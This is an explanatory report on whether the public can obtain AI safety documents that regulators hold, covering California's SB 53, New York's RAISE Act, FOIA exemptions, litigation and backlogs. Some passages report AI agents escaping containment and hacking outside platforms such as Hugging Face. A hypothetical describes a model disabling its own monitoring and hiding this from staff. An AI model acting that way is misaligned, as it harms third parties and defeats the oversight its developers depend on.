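# Public Records Access to AI Safety Documents Held by Regulators

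## What regulators hold and how public records laws work

Public records laws give the public a right to request documents that government bodies hold. In the United States, the federal law is the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA), and each state has its own law. Britain and the European Union have equivalents. These laws are now relevant to artificial intelligence because the companies that train the most capable models have begun to send governments unpublished safety documents, including reports of serious incidents, summaries of risk assessments, model descriptions and test results.

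If an AI developer loses control of a model and someone is injured, California law requires the company to report the incident to the state's emergency agency. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts such reports from the state's Public Records Act, so the agency can refuse a reporter's request for one. The bill also allows the agency to send a copy to the federal government, where California's exemption does not apply. A request there would follow a different process and might have a different outcome.

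### The documents and their holders

Senate Bill 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have further duties. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event:

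- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

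A theft of model weights that hurts nobody therefore falls outside the first item. The report can also contain little detail. The state's reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model.

Large developers must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Developers submit both kinds of document confidentially through a web portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where members of the public can also report incidents.

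New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes duties close to California's but a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or having good reason to believe so. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office may write rules requiring more, including information about what followed an incident. As in California, the legislature exempted the incident reports and the internal-use assessments from the state's records law, according to the insurance publisher IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

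Other governments and agencies receive different papers, some of them only because developers agree to hand them over.

| Holder | Safety documents it receives | Required or voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Required |
| California Attorney General | Warnings from developers' employees | Voluntary for the employee |
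| New York Department of Financial Services | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk assessments; ownership statements | Required from January 2027 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US Commerce Department) | Material for testing models, and the results | Voluntary, by agreement |
| UK AI Security Institute | Material for testing models, and the results | Voluntary, by agreement |
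| US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Crash reports from driverless and driver-assisted cars | Required |
| European Commission's AI Office | Safety frameworks, model reports, serious-incident reports | Duties under the EU's AI Act; a voluntary code sets out how to meet them |

The White House also has a framework for reviewing AI models, which has already drawn a lawsuit. FOIA covers only part of the White House. The statute names the Executive Office of the President among the bodies it covers, but it does not cover the Office of the President itself, according to the FOIA Advisory Committee's *Statutory Reform Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations*. The committee, a panel of officials and outside experts, advises the National Archives.

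### Published, submitted, kept

Some of developers' safety documents are available without a records request. California requires large developers to publish their framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a report summarizing their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it where they safely can.

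Documents that developers submit in confidence are the ones a records request may or may not obtain. These include incident reports, quarterly summaries, and most of what testing institutes receive.

The California Legislature required developers to keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years, but in their own files. The full assessments behind the quarterly summaries can stay there too. Records laws of the kind discussed here do not reach these files, because they apply to documents that a public body holds. FindLaw's copy of the *Freedom of Information Act Guide, September 1998* describes FOIA as covering virtually every record that a federal agency possesses. A government's legal right to obtain a document is not enough to bring it under these laws. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), researchers who had worked on a federally funded diabetes study held the raw data,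 which the government had a right to obtain but had never obtained. The Supreme Court ruled that the data were not agency records. If an attorney general or a regulator collected a developer's unredacted files in an investigation, they would become government records, and the exemptions would then determine whether they could be withheld.

If the exemption were lifted, a successful request for one of California's quarterly documents would yield a summary, but the tests and arguments behind it would still be in private hands.

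### The course of a request

Take the reporter again, and suppose that California has passed the incident report to a federal agency. She writes to that agency. Her request must reasonably describe the records and follow the agency's published procedure, according to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) in *Freedom of Information Act*; with few exceptions she need not explain why she wants them. The agency has 20 working days to respond and can take 10 more in unusual circumstances. (A California agency has 10 calendar days to decide whether it will disclose, and can extend that by 14.)

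Staff then search for the report using the requester's description. A reporter who does not know that an incident report exists cannot easily describe it, and courts have never settled what counts as a single "record". An agency may also decline to confirm or deny that it has the document if disclosing whether it exists would reveal exempt information.

If the company that wrote the report believes it contains commercial secrets, the agency must usually consult the company before releasing it. Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, requires federal agencies to notify the business that supplied the information, give it a reasonable time to object, and consider any objection. If the agency still intends to release the document, it must explain why in writing, early enough for the company to go to court before the release date. The agency doesn't have to notify the company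 if it has already decided to withhold the document.

Next, officials compare the text with FOIA's nine exemptions. An exempt passage does not normally make the whole document exempt. The U.S. Department of Justice reminds agencies that FOIA requires them to release "any reasonably segregable portion" of a record after removing the exempt parts. An agency might, for example, release an incident report's date and a general account of the harm but black out the technical cause.

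A requester who is refused records, or receives them with redactions, can appeal within the agency. The requester can also ask for mediation from the Office of Government Information Services, the federal FOIA ombudsman, which cannot order an agency to release records. The office handled 6,061 requests for help in fiscal 2025 with about ten staff.

After that, the requester can sue in federal court. The judge reviews the refusal without presuming that the agency was right, and may read the disputed document in private. The requester will find it hard to argue for the document's release because she has not seen it. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington addressed this problem by requiring the government to list what it withheld and match each item to an exemption. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index. For AI documents, the index can be useful even if the requester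 loses, since it may disclose that a report exists, when an official received it, and roughly what it covers.

Although the law favors requesters on paper, they seldom win in court. The FOIA Advisory Committee's subcommittee cites scholarship that puts the government's success rate at about 90 percent and attributes it to judges' habit of deferring to sworn statements from agencies, especially on national security. Part of that rate may reflect agencies giving up weak cases early, but appeals courts do say that they give "substantial weight" to detailed agency explanations on national security.

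### Four exemptions and the foreseeable-harm rule

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified, under an executive order, in the interest of national defense or foreign policy. An assessment of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon could plausibly qualify.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure. That statute must either leave the agency no choice about withholding or set out particular criteria for withholding or types of material to be withheld. Since 2009, Congress has also required new secrecy statutes to cite Exemption 3 by its paragraph number, though courts disagree about how strictly to apply this requirement.

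Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtains from outside sources. It is the natural exemption to invoke for a document that a developer has submitted. Whether it applies depends largely on the meaning of "confidential," which the Supreme Court read broadly in 2019.

Exemption 5 protects memos within and between agencies that a court would treat as privileged in a lawsuit, mainly the advice and drafts that precede a decision. It does not normally cover a company's own report, but it may well cover, for up to 25 years, a memo in which an official analyzes that report and recommends a response.

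Congress added a foreseeable-harm rule to FOIA in 2016, so fitting an exemption is no longer enough to justify withholding a record. An agency may withhold only if it "reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest" that an exemption protects, or if law prohibits disclosure, according to FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard*, a reference page from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. One court has read this as requiring a "more particularized inquiry" into the harm that releasing the specific material would cause. On that reading, an agency could not reject a request for an incident report merely because the report came from a company and contains technical detail.

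The foreseeable harm rule does not require agencies to release material exempt under Exemption 3, according to the statutory text set out in *Foreseeable Harm* (Pollack and Singh, 2023). An agency relying on a secrecy statute need only show that the document falls within it. An agency relying on Exemption 4 has more to explain, at least where no other law forbids the release.

How much the rule affects agencies' decisions is disputed. Requesters on the FOIA Advisory Committee complain that agencies recite it without applying it, and the subcommittee reports that agencies deny nearly three-quarters of all requests in part or in full. That figure includes requests where officials removed only a home address, so it is weak evidence of needless secrecy. The subcommittee suggests that Congress might require a "specific identifiable harm", which would at least give judges a firmer standard to apply.

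None of these four exemptions has a public-interest test. If a document meets an exemption's terms, and the agency has shown foreseeable harm where required, a requester cannot win its release by proving that the public badly needs to know. Other laws allow that argument. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 requires officials to weigh the public interest before refusing a document on grounds of commercial harm, though not where another statute forbids disclosure. The EU's rules provide for the release of commercial documents when there is an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. California's records act has a general clause that lets an agency withhold a document only if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure, but the exemption for AI incident reports is separate and involves no weighing.

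### State secrecy and federal copies

Exemption 3 bears on the California reporter's second request because "statute" there means an act of Congress. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) describes the exemption as covering nondisclosure provisions from "federal statutes other than the FOIA". FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 3* refers to hundreds of these. A state legislature cannot add to them, so California's exemption of incident reports from the California Public Records Act determines only what California agencies must release.

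Incident reports could reach the federal government in two ways. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send them, after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. California law also allows the office to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, and a developer could then comply by meeting those standards instead. The federal standards need not require a report to California, so the incident report might exist only in a federal file, and FOIA would govern access to it from the start.

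A federal official holding such a report could not cite Senate Bill 53 to withhold it. She would probably cite Exemption 4, or Exemption 1 if the contents were classified, and would have to justify the choice. The federal agency would therefore owe the reporter an explanation that the state agency does not, though this does not make release likely.

Congress could remove the difference with a short provision, as it has for other safety inquiries. The U.S. Department of Justice's list of Exemption 3 statutes includes a section of the National Construction Safety Team Act, which covers investigations of building failures by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The section lets the institute's director withhold information from an investigation if the director finds that disclosure might jeopardize public safety, and a federal court accepted it as an Exemption 3 statute in 2011.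 The institute also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the section applies only to buildings. Another statute on the list, which is closer to AI testing, protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that arise from cooperative research agreements between federal laboratories and companies.

### When the company sues

Companies that submit records to an agency can take it to court, as requesters can. In the 1970s Chrysler, as a government contractor, had to file reports on the makeup of its workforce and its affirmative action plans. When the Defense Department's supply agency proposed to release some of them under FOIA, Chrysler sued to stop it, arguing that the law's exemptions forbade disclosure.

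The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). It held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to. It also held that Chrysler could not sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law against officials who reveal business secrets without legal authority. But the company could ask a court to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenges to federal agencies, and a release that violated the Trade Secrets Act would be unlawful under that law. Lawyers call this a reverse-FOIA suit. California courts have allowed a similar action under state law since the appeals court decision in *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012).

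When a requester sues, the agency has to defend its refusal before a judge who in principle owes it no deference. When a company sues to stop a release, the judge reviews the record the agency compiled at the time and asks mainly whether the decision was reasonable and lawful. An agency that has documented its reasons well therefore has a fair chance of winning against a developer that wants a report kept secret. The developer may still gain much from suing, because a court can block the release while the case proceeds, and if the report is about a model already on the market, a year's delay may be nearly as useful as winning.

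### Delay

Most requesters face delays long before a judge is involved. The Office of Government Information Services' *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that, across the 15 Cabinet departments and 10 independent agencies, full-time FOIA staff fell by 16 percent between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, while the backlog of overdue requests rose by 27 percent. The office's *Appendix B* (2026) breaks the figures down. The agencies below matter most for AI documents and for precedents from older industries. Commerce is the parent of the federal AI testing center, Transportation receives car-crash and aircraft safety reports, and Health and Human Services includes the medicines regulator.

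| Agency | Full-time FOIA staff, fiscal 2024 to 2025 | Backlogged requests, fiscal 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | 89 to 66 | 1,410 to 1,968 |
| Transportation | 147 to 137 | 8,048 to 11,250 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 14 to 14 | 97 to 144 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 252 to 214 | 1,564 to 1,663 |
| Health and Human Services | 406 to 333 | 12,685 to 18,360 |
| All 25 agencies | 5,085 to 4,272 | 255,890 to 324,543 |

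The staff losses in the second column must explain part of the backlog changes in the third, but other factors matter too. The Treasury lost 39 percent of its FOIA staff and its backlog barely moved, while the Defense Department lost about 1 percent and its backlog grew by 42 percent. Demand was also rising. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) counts a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal 2025, and the government-wide backlog reached 339,671.

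These counts of overdue requests do not show how long any one request will take, but individual cases give some idea. The news outlet NOTUS reported in *The Trump Administration Is Dismantling FOIA* that the Office of Management and Budget estimated three to five years for a request about one political appointee's calendar. The Energy Department announced that it would close every pending request from before October 2024 unless the requester wrote in to keep it open. A reporter who misses such a notice loses her place in the queue and has to file again.

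When an agency doesn't respond to a request, the usual remedy is a lawsuit. A requester can go straight to court once the agency misses the statutory deadline, and missed deadlines are the most common cause of FOIA litigation. Relying on lawsuits favors news organizations and advocacy groups with lawyers over a lone academic. Lawsuits also add to the backlog, because staff must put court-ordered deadlines ahead of other requests. The courts are slow as well. Requesters filed 997 FOIA suits in calendar 2025, 649 of them in the federal trial court in Washington. A judge there complained in 2021 that such cases made up almost a quarter of the civil docket and that many took years.

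Among its 11 recommendations of 2026, the FOIA Advisory Committee asked Congress to make agencies fund their FOIA offices well enough to answer on time, and to create a specialized FOIA court with expert judges. The judges and officials its subcommittee consulted liked the idea of a court, though the subcommittee interviewed only two judges. The committee also wants Congress to reaffirm that courts must decide withholding disputes independently, and to require agencies to publish, at least quarterly, logs of the requests they receive. For AI documents, the logs could be the most useful of these measures in the short run, since a researcher could see that someone had already asked for a developer's report and whether the agency had released it.

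The committee can only advise. Agencies and others have adopted, at least in part, 35 of the 67 recommendations from its earlier terms, but those terms dealt largely with changes that agencies could make themselves. Seven of the new recommendations need Congress to act, and NOTUS found little interest there in FOIA reform. The committee also suggested that its successors consider whether to replace the 20-working-day deadline with a more realistic one. That might well reduce the number of lawsuits, but it would not by itself get any document released sooner.

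## California and New York: incident reports exempted by the AI laws

California and New York both require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and the same statutes exempt those reports from the states' public records laws. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Each exemption is a few lines long and covers the incident report itself, but leaves open whether related records are exempt, such as what officials wrote to each other after reading the report.

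### What California exempted

In SB 53 the California Legislature exempted three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act:

- reports of critical safety incidents submitted to the Office of Emergency Services;
- reports of assessments of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, which reach the office as periodic summaries;
- reports from "covered employees" under the bill's whistleblower chapter.

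Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can take a warning to the Attorney General, to a federal authority, or to someone inside the company with the power to act. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed this group. California's older whistleblower law still protects an engineer on another team who writes to the Attorney General, but her letter is not a covered employee's report, so only the ordinary exemptions would shield it from a records request.

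The exemption covers incident reports submitted to the Office of Emergency Services, so it also excludes some incident notices. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and that authority might be a city police department. The ordinary rules for police records would govern a notice sent only to the police.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers a report of an event that turns out not to be a critical safety incident. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, in the state's view, the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A cautious developer might report such an event anyway. A requester could then cite the state's own reading of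 the threshold to argue that the document is not "a report of a critical safety incident" and so is not exempt. The office would presumably answer that the developer had submitted the document as a critical safety incident report.

Officials must handle the three kinds of document differently. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports and covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The clause that allows this does not list the internal-use summaries, which the Office of Emergency Services must restrict to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 places no such restriction on incident reports, and although the office does not have to release them, nothing in the bill forbids it. An official could publish one to warn the public, though the developer might sue to block the release, as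 Waymo did over records it had filed with another California agency.

The list of exempt documents changed as the bill moved through the Legislature. One version collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, with a high-level summary of each going to the Attorney General. It would also have exempted those summaries. Legislators later dropped both the audits and their exemption. A September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee describes another change, in which legislators replaced the publication of developers' internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries sent to the state. Amendments also narrowed most of the incident definition to events that cause actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology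 industry.

### The finding behind the exemption

California's constitution gives the public a right of access to the writings of public officials. When the Legislature limits that right, it must adopt findings that show what interest it is protecting and why that interest needs protection. The Legislature's one-sentence finding for SB 53 is that the three kinds of document may include material whose release "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

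The Legislature found only that some reports might contain dangerous material, but it exempted all of them permanently. In that finding, it did not mention trade secrets or the idea that developers will report more freely in confidence. In its general findings, it also declared that greater transparency can advance accountability and public trust.

A court would probably accept the finding as sufficient. But the same section of the constitution requires courts to read limits on public access narrowly, which would help a requester in the doubtful cases above. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes. Those purposes include both transparency and safety, so both a requester and a developer opposing disclosure could cite that provision.

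### New York's two versions

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. She had already agreed with legislators to change it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed the replacement, which closely follows California's law.

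The December text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the replacement is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The differences between the two texts matter a good deal to anyone who wants documents.

| | Signed December 2025 | As amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General; Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
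| Theft or escape of model weights | Reportable without injury, if it gives evidence of increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if death or injury results, or if it leads to catastrophic harm |
| Exemption from the Freedom of Information Law | None | Incident reports and internal-use risk assessments |
| State access to the unredacted safety document | On request, with only the redactions that federal law requires | No right in the act |
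| Retention of the unredacted text | While the model is deployed, plus five years | Five years |
| Records of specific tests | Developer keeps enough detail for others to repeat them | No such duty |
| Internal-use risk summaries | None | Every three months, or on an agreed schedule |
| Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the December version, a New York agency that received an incident report would have needed an ordinary exemption to withhold it. The Attorney General and the emergency division could also have demanded a developer's safety protocol almost in full, including passages the company had blacked out as trade secrets. But the bill required developers to "grant" access, so if officials had read the protocol on the company's premises and kept no copy, reporters might have had no state record to request.

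The amendment removed this right of access and added the exemption. In return, the state gets regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which the public also cannot see.

New York's exemption appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to" section 1421 of the General Business Law, but that section deals with what developers publish. The duty to send summaries to the state is in section 1422. The equivalent cross-reference in California's law is correct, so New York's drafters may have copied the clause and then moved the duty. A requester could argue that the summaries are not exempt, but the argument would probably fail because section 1422 provides for developers to submit them confidentially.

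New York's exemption does not mention employees' reports, so an employee's warning would come under the ordinary public records rules unless the employee submitted it through the portal as a critical safety incident report. Legislators removed the whistleblower section from the RAISE Act before passing it. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* explains that the office of Alex Bores, the act's Assembly sponsor, believed existing labor law already covered most of the same conduct.

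The exemption does not cover other documents that the office requires by rule, which could include copies of developers' safety frameworks. If the office required unredacted frameworks, a requester could ask for them under the ordinary public records law, which would restore something close to the access that the amendment removed. The exemption also does not cover the ownership statements that large developers must file, and the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed them.

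### Redacted frameworks and the five-year rule

New York's act now has the same rules as California's for redacting published safety documents, including the duty to keep the unredacted text for five years. Neither statute specifies when the five years begin. If they begin at publication, a developer could discard the original text while the model was still on sale, which New York's December version would have prevented. Neither statute gives officials a right to see the unredacted text on request, so a state would have to use its general investigative powers to obtain it. In either state, a reader who suspects that a company has redacted something embarrassing rather than a trade secret can complain to the Attorney General, who is the only one who can sue for a penalty.

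### One incident, four requests

Suppose in the spring of 2027 a large developer's model disables part of its own monitoring during ordinary work and conceals this from staff. The company decides this meets the fourth definition of a critical safety incident, which covers deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It files a report in New York within 72 hours and another in California within 15 days. A reporter hears a rumor and asks each state for the report, officials' emails about it, and the number of incident reports the state has received. She also asks a federal agency for the copy she believes it received from California.

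| Request | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| The incident report | Settled: exempt | Settled: exempt |
| Officials' emails about it | Open: ordinary exemptions apply | Open: ordinary exemptions apply |
| The number of reports received | Open, with a good case for release | Open, with a good case for release |
| A copy held by a federal agency | Settled that FOIA governs; result open | Settled that FOIA governs; result open |
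| A copy held by another state agency | Probably exempt | Settled: exempt |

A reporter who requests an incident report won't get it from either state if the office holding it invokes the exemption. The exemption covers the whole document, so she can't get a redacted version with the date and a general description. Nor can she overcome the exemption by arguing that the public needs to know. The office may also decline to say whether the report exists, though neither AI law expressly allows that.

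A requester has a better chance of getting officials' emails about an incident report than the report itself. An email about a report is not itself a report, and neither legislature exempted "records relating to" an incident. Officials would black out sentences that repeat what the developer wrote, and a court would probably let them, since a requester could otherwise get around the exemption by asking for emails that discuss the report. The remaining text could still show who read the report, when they read it, whether anyone called the company, and whether the office told another agency. California's ordinary public records rules protect some drafts and deliberations, largely by balancing the interests for and against disclosure. New York's Freedom of Information Law lets agencies withhold internal communications, but not the factual tabulations or final decisions in them.

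California agencies have 10 days to decide whether to disclose records, but producing them can take far longer. Voice of San Diego's *A Big Public Records Bummer* (2026) describes a recent Court of Appeal decision as a signal that agencies may take "months or years" to fulfill requests.

The total number of reports contains none of the material that worried the Legislature. Records laws generally do not require an agency to create a new document to answer a question, so the reporter should ask for one that already exists, such as the portal's log or an internal tally. The office could object that, with so few frontier developers, even a number might identify one of them. That is a poor reason to withhold an annual total, though a stronger one for withholding weekly counts.

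The state exemptions do not protect the federal copy, because FOIA recognizes only secrecy provisions that Congress has enacted. New York's act also exempts reports that the office passes to "another governmental entity", but only from New York's own records law. That clause covers a copy sent to the state Attorney General, for example. California has no equivalent clause, but its exemption applies to the report itself rather than to a particular holder, so another California agency could very likely rely on it.

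The reporter needs to find out which federal agency has the report. She could ask the Office of Emergency Services for its cover letter, which is not an incident report. If the letter names the recipient and the date, she would have the description that a FOIA request needs.

CalMatters (2025) reported that California would also share the contents of incident reports with legislators and the Governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets. The Legislature's own files fall under the Legislative Open Records Act instead of the Public Records Act. The legislative act has its own exemptions, and SB 53 does not mention it. It is unclear whether a reporter could get a copy from the Legislature, though the act strongly protects correspondence with individual legislators.

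### What the ordinary exemptions would have given

Without a special exemption, the Office of Emergency Services could still have refused many requests. California's ordinary exemption for records of complaints and investigations expressly covers the office, as well as the Attorney General and the police. A court would have had to decide whether a report that every developer must file counts as a complaint or as part of an investigation. The state's rules of evidence also protect trade secrets. Finally, an agency can withhold a record under the general balancing clause, but only if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure.

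Under the balancing clause, the agency must justify withholding the specific document requested. The word "clearly" means that the requester wins close cases. The agency must also release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

California's reporting form collects little information. If the balancing clause governed, the agency would find it hard to withhold the date and whether the incident involved internal use once the company had contained the problem. It would probably release part of the short statement of what happened. An account of how the model evaded its monitoring might stay secret for years. The requester would receive perhaps half a page, but it would name the company and confirm that an incident had occurred.

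Without the special exemption, the internal-use summaries would still be easier to withhold than incident reports. They concern unreleased models, so a developer could make a serious trade-secret claim for much of the text, and the public interest in any one quarterly summary is less immediate than in an injury. Employees' warnings to the Attorney General would most likely have stayed confidential as complaints. On this reading, the special exemption matters most for incident reports and least for employees' reports.

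California's general records law requires police agencies to give a victim certain information about an incident, subject to conditions, according to the summary in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1195* (2013). SB 53 has no such provision for someone injured when a developer loses control of a model, so that person would have to seek the incident report through a lawsuit.

New York's ordinary public records law has no general balancing clause, so to withhold a record, an agency must fit it into a listed exception, such as trade secrets whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position, or information that could endanger someone's life or safety. Under that law, the Department of Financial Services would have had to explain how an incident report fit an exception. The law is also less explicit than FOIA about releasing the remainder of a partly exempt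 document. On December 5, 2025, the governor vetoed a bill on redacting exempt parts of records before disclosure, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 6613*. New York requesters therefore lost less from the RAISE Act's exemption than Californians did from SB 53's, but the RAISE Act still relieved the agency of having to give a specific reason.

### The annual summaries

From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The state's Attorney General must do the same for covered employees' reports. New York's office begins its yearly reports on January 1, 2028. All three must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

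A reader should be able to learn roughly how many incidents a state reviewed in a year, and might see a trend after several years. The aggregate reports may also break the total down by kind of incident, or by whether the model was in internal use, though neither statute requires it. The reader will not learn which company or model was involved, so she can't compare an incident with the developer's published safety framework or tell whether a particular company reported on time. If only one incident of a given kind occurs in a year, officials may have to omit even its category to keep it anonymous.

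The totals will also have gaps. California's office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public, so the totals would leave out any tips it did not review. California has no annual summary of the internal-use assessments. New York's office may add "any information" it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could describe the assessments in general terms.

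California's first report may contain very little. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack or the other cases Mission Local lists, in which systems at Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations' live systems and OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The state's own November 2026 announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If the first summary counts one incident or none, that will be evidence that the law's definition is narrow, not that the year was safe.

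Neither statute requires the agencies to post these reports online. California's go to the Governor and the Legislature, and the California Assembly's *State and Local Agency Reports* (2026) refers readers to a website that lists the agency reports the Legislature receives. New York's go to the governor, legislative leaders and senior members of two committees. The exemptions do not cover the summaries, so a reader who cannot find one can request it under ordinary public records law.

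### Arguments for and against the exemptions

California's official reason for the exemption is security. A report on how a model evaded its developer's monitoring could help someone else do the same, and publicity in the first days could hamper efforts to contain the incident. This is a good reason to withhold those passages while they remain dangerous, but not to withhold the date or the fact that someone was injured. For published frameworks, the Legislature settled for redactions. Defenders of the exemption can answer that a company has months to decide what to redact from its framework, while an emergency agency would have days to judge which sentences in an unfamiliar technical report are hazardous, and could not reverse a mistaken disclosure.

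Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for the exemption, since ordinary law already protects them. The exemption adds certainty, because a developer does not have to trust an official to recognize a secret or go to court when the official fails to. But it also means that nobody checks whether the information is a secret, and a one-paragraph account of an accident often isn't one.

A third argument is that confidentiality produces earlier and fuller reports. A company that has 72 hours to write to New York may not yet know what went wrong. If it expects its first guess to become public, it will write less, and its lawyers will be quicker to conclude that a borderline event does not qualify. Federal judges once accepted a similar argument about nuclear safety reports. The argument is weaker when reports are compulsory and backed by penalties. Both states require reports but penalize only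 large developers, by up to $1 million per violation in California. Smaller frontier developers face no fine for failing to report. Every developer also has to judge for itself whether a model's deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The argument is therefore fairly strong for small companies and borderline events, but much weaker for a large company whose model has killed someone.

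Critics can object that the exemption involves no balancing and applies in the same way to a contained act of deception and to an accident with more than 50 deaths. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that favors stronger AI rules, points out that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify that companies comply. Enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The exemption weakens the first of these by keeping incident reports from the media.

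The best defense of the exemption is that the government can still see the reports. Officials can send incident reports to the Legislature and the Governor, and the law penalizes large developers for materially false statements about catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy while government bodies verify companies' claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that the Legislature cited in its findings. This approach works if officials read the reports and act on them, but outside researchers have little way to check whether they do, other than requesting the officials' emails.

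The exemptions also have no end date, so a report filed in 2026 will still be exempt in 2046, long after the model has gone out of use. By contrast, California's *AB 748* (2018) lets police agencies withhold recordings of a "critical incident" for only 45 days unless they can justify a longer period. In New York, a bill advanced in March 2026 that would have made companies periodically re-apply for the exceptions covering their records, but BillTrack50 lists it as having died that June.

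Forty-five days of confidentiality would be too short for AI incident reports, because a weakness in one model may persist in its successors, and a developer may need many months to fix it. That objection does not apply to a longer limit, such as a review after five years with a power to extend the exemption. Neither act provides for any review of whether an individual report should stay exempt. California's Department of Technology must reconsider SB 53's definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but no other part of the act. New York's office can recommend any change to the state's act in its annual report, so from 2028 it could propose an end date for the exemption.

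### Developments up to December 2026

By early December 2026, neither state had published a summary, and neither was yet required to. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page explains how to submit reports but doesn't give the number received. There appear to be no publicly known refusals of records requests or court cases over either exemption. California's exemption had been in force for less than a year, and New York's did not yet apply.

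Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so one incident might soon produce reports in three states. A requester would need to check each state's exemption separately, because California's exemption does not apply to records held by Illinois.

California may soon collect more incident reports. In the November announcement, the governor recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The governor had also recently signed two bills, one creating a framework for independent organizations that verify AI systems and the other creating a state registry of AI auditors. If the Legislature widens the definition of an incident and leaves the exemption as it is, the state will hold many more reports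 that the public cannot see, although the annual totals will be more informative. The verifiers' findings would be open to a records request only if the state obtained copies, and the Legislature would then have to decide whether to exempt those too. The earlier draft of SB 53 would have exempted audit summaries.

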